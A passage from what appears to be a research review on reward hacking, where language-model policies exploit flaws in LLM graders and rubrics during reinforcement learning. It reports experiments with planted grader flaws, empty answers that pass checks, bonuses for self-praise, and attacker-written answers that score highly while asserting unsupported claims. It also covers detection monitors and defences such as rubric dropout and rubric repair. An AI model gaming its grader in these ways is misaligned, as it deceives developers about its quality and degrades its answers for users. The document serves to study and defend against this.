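| Grader's acceptance rate | 6 of 12 runs | 0.937 |
| Policy's production rate | 2 of 12 runs | 0.847 |
| Low static accuracy of the grader | – | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited flaw had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest production rate. A developer who can test only the grader can still use acceptance rates to learn most of what she needs to know about which flaws are dangerous, but she is much less likely to identify the one that the policy will exploit first.

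In six further runs, the researchers planted only two flaws per run, in 3–3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and recorded their predictions before training. In one pair, the policy produced the first flaw in 2.1% of its answers and the grader accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. The second flaw had rates of 0.6% and 90%, for an exposure of 1.4, and the policy exploited the first. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the policy would exploit in all six runs. It also predicted a range of steps in which exploitation would begin, and exploitation always began in the first half of that range.

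No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 became established in the main runs, probably because the runs stopped after 300 steps. The first flaw to take over in a run had accumulated between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by the time it did, and halving a flaw's exposure roughly doubled the time before it took over. Longer training could therefore let less exposed flaws spread.

Exposure predicts only which flaw spreads first. In six runs, a second flaw spread later, and each time the grader accepted it more often than the first. The training algorithm, GRPO, rewards an answer by comparing its score with those of other answers to the same prompt. Once most answers contain a flaw that passes 61% of the time, only something that passes more often can do better than average.

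#### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

The researchers ran the main experiment on two sets of problems. Before fine-tuning, the policy had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on the hard set. Flaws with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread on the easy set.

Much of this happens because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. It divides each score's difference from the mean by the standard deviation of the eight scores, so an answer gets an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one the grader accepts, but only 0.35 if it is one of seven. On a hard prompt, an empty answer that passes may well be the only one accepted, and it then gets the larger advantage.

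The policy also gains less from cheating on problems it can solve. Early in training, the graders that accepted empty answers passed roughly 20% of all answers on hard prompts and 65% on easy ones. An exploit that passes 60% of the time would therefore greatly raise the pass rate on hard prompts but slightly lower it on easy ones. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

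#### An accurate grader with a costly flaw

The more accurate of two related graders was easier to exploit. One was a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the other was a version that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to check answers. Fine-tuning had raised balanced accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers from 93.3% to 97.9%. But the fine-tuned grader accepted one kind of empty answer on 63% of problems and another on 61%, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one.

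Measuring accuracy on a fixed test set can easily miss such a flaw. The policy originally produced empty answers so rarely that a test set of 1,000 answers would usually contain none. Fine-tuning the grader can therefore improve its measured accuracy while making it worse on answers outside the test set.

Larger graders weren't reliably safer either. The smallest, xVerify, has half a billion parameters and returns only a short verdict. It accepted each kind of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model from 2026, accepted one kind on 85% of problems and almost never accepted the others. The comparison shows that a narrow task doesn't need a large grader. It doesn't show that small graders are safer in general, because xVerify was built specifically to check answers.

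None of the three runs without planted flaws led to exploitation, and neither did a separate run without them against the fine-tuned grader. The experiment therefore shows which flaw a policy will amplify once it produces several, but not that this policy would have found any by itself. A larger policy may try things that the 14 planted flaws don't cover, and careless fine-tuning data could introduce flaws by accident.

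### What policies learn from rubrics

In rubric-based training, the policy's reward is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that an LLM grader marks as met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy this way on medical and science questions. In each field, they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. To get a gold score, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same answers.

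With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the proxy score rose sharply while the gold score rose much less and levelled off. To see how much of the proxy gain was false, the researchers looked at the criteria the grader had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these criteria that all three frontier models reject. During training it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

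HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written rubrics, showed the same split. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner.

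The researchers used GPT-5.4 to explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three groups. In 36% of cases, a grader gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion. For example, it might credit a summary of the beach post that mentions the first date but leaves out the request for tips, when the criterion requires both. In 35%, a grader credited something that the summary merely implied, such as that the writer is nervous. In the other 29%, the summary was on the right topic but not specific enough, for example when it mentions an outing and the criterion asks for a bicycle ride.

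GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. A stronger grader seems to make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

#### When the grader is right and the rubric is wrong

A policy can also exploit the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to its starting version. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting version on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

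About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or other things it should avoid. Listing facts that a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways one could mislead. During training, the policy went from meeting 28% of the criteria for what to include to meeting 43%, while its score on the criteria for what to avoid fell slightly. Its answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

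The verdicts without rubrics came from the same three models, so they may reflect the models' biases. But LLM graders tend to favour long answers, and these three preferred the shorter ones. The researchers didn't test whether adding more criteria about errors would fix the problem.

These rubrics had many criteria for each prompt. A single rubric distilled from a few dozen human comparisons, like Xie and colleagues', could have the same gaps, because the people comparing answers may never see the kind of bad answer that training produces.

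### Planting a bias and finding when it takes over

In most training runs, nobody knows exactly what biases the grader has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues added a known bias to theirs. The grader scored answers with a rubric, then a second check added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: particular words, a certain format, a tone of blessing, or praise of itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight runs.

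This took between 68 and 478 steps. Within each dataset, the policy found features sooner if they had tended to appear in good answers early in training. A blessing tone on health questions was about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy began exploiting it at step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, and the policy began exploiting it only at steps 460 and 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on real quality also makes the policy produce features that happen to accompany it more often, which gives the policy more chances to receive the bonus. With six runs, the pattern is only plausible, but it fits the idea of exposure.

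Exploitation made the policy worse in some of these runs. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

#### Detecting exploitation without a gold score

Scoring every checkpoint with several frontier models can reveal exploitation, but it is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that uses only the policy and the rubrics. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers to each prompt, and measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

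gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)] per token

The gap is close to zero when the policy, without seeing the rubric, writes as though it had. In each of the four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the gold score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the gold score's peak. With the weak grader, the gap stopped improving halfway through training, while the proxy score kept climbing until near the end. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training. However, the method compares the policy's answers with its own rubric-guided answers, so it can't detect anything the rubric leaves out.

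Wang, Hao and colleagues built an LLM agent that reads training logs to find the step where exploitation began. It had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the planted bias. It compared early answers with late ones, identified a likely change, then narrowed down when it began. Across the six exploited runs, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six cases. A single flattering or oddly formatted answer may look harmless, and the shift becomes obvious only across many answers over time. Each run had one strong planted bias, and a mixture of weaker ones would probably be harder to find.

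### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to stop policies from relying on any one rubric criterion. They trained policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to produce a gold score every 20 steps. With ordinary training on medical rubrics, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, its gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

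Almost all of the weak grader's errors gave too much credit. At step 600, it credited many criteria that the gold grader rejected, while the reverse happened on at most 3.1% of criteria. Random errors would have gone in both directions, so most of the gap between the two graders was bias.

*Rubric dropout* removes a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step and computes the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. If a policy has learned to use a standard layout to satisfy a vague criterion, such as being well organised, it gets credit for this only at the steps that keep that criterion.

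The table shows the average gold score between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy | Questions | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout helped in almost every case, but mainly by slowing the decline in gold scores. Peak gold scores were similar with and without it, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from dropout. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score still fell 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than without dropout. Each result comes from a single training run.

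It isn't clear why the method works. Suppose two answers each score 1 point above average on the full rubric. One gets its lead from a single criterion, and the other gets 0.1 from each of ten. With 50% dropout, both leads average 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.5 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward for exploiting a single criterion noisier, but no smaller on average than the reward for a lead spread over ten. By the earlier argument, that noise should average out over a long run. Yang and colleagues offer this analysis only as an intuition.

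Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes dropping criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward clear structure, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only one time in eight, while dropping them as a group removes them half the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raised the gold score more than dropping them separately, for every policy size and in both subjects. A published method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it concentrated the reward on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

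### Attacking a rubric before training

A developer can look for gaps in a rubric before a policy does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models do this in a loop:

1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate model confirms that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. Another model revises the rubric so that the answer loses points.
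4. A reviewer checks that the revision catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria.

For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris. An answer that also places Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the revised rubric also checks the continent. The loop runs for at most seven rounds.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects instead of writing out an actual bad answer. The average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7 on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria.

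The researchers then trained three policies on each type of rubric, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The lead over the next-best method was often small. On a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the repaired rubrics won 24.3% of its comparisons, against 22.8% with the next-best rubrics and 15.6% before training. The researchers say they have only indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking, because it rests on results that correct for length and style. They didn't track a gold score during training, and they used GPT-4.1 to judge the final policies after a smaller model from the same family had graded them in training.

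Removing one flaw may also just lead the policy to exploit another. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeated two runs with a rule that rejected the flaw the policy had exploited first. The policy began exploiting a different flaw only 10 and 20 steps later.

#### Stress tests on impossible tasks

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) tests rubrics on requests that no honest answer can satisfy. Each of its 169 tasks provides documents and asks for a conclusion they don't support. A language model writes a rubric for the task, then an attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer meant to score as high as possible. The rubric fails if this answer makes claims that a prepared list of permitted and forbidden statements rules out, yet scores at least as high as an honest answer.

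One task required the exact probability that ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the documents reported no prevention trials. The generated rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero. A grader using this rubric gave 100 points to an answer that stated as fact that the probability was zero, and 36 points to an honest answer that said the documents gave no such number.

On 150 of the tasks, rubrics written by eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time, and on 45 especially hard ones, they failed between 36% and 98% of the time. Rubrics based on the prepared lists never failed on those 45. This result is partly built into the test, because the same lists define what counts as a violation, but it shows that someone who knows the limits of the evidence can write a reliable rubric. Telling the models to reward faithful use of evidence lowered the failure rate for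 all three models tested, but the best still failed on 22% of the hard tasks.

The exact failure rates are not very reliable because they depend on which model checks for violations. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only that model, the rate was 33%, 67% or 76%. The stress test also doesn't train a policy, and its attacker can read the rubric, whereas a policy in training usually receives only its scores and has to find the flaw by chance. A stress test therefore measures how readily the grader accepts a bad answer, but not how often a particular policy would write one.

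### Updating the grader with the policy

Dropout and repair both leave the underlying rubric fixed while the policy changes. The alternative is to revise the grader during training, using the policy's latest answers. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* did this by adding criteria as new errors appeared. Qin and colleagues name three methods from 2026, EvoRubrics, DynamicRubric and ARCO, that adapt the rubric or the grader alongside the policy.

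This could help because, under the bias-plus-noise model, a bias accumulates by rewarding the same feature at every step. If the grader stops rewarding that feature once it has become common, the policy loses that reward and has to find another flaw to exploit. Relabelling does the same for a reward model, but it requires new human comparisons.

Updating the grader automatically avoids that cost but makes errors harder to notice. The meaning of the proxy score changes with each update, so a rising score is even weaker evidence of progress, and a developer needs a fixed gold score to compare checkpoints. The update also requires information about which of the new answers are bad. If that information comes from another LLM grader with the same bias, that grader will approve the answers that exploit the bias, and the updated grader will keep rewarding them.
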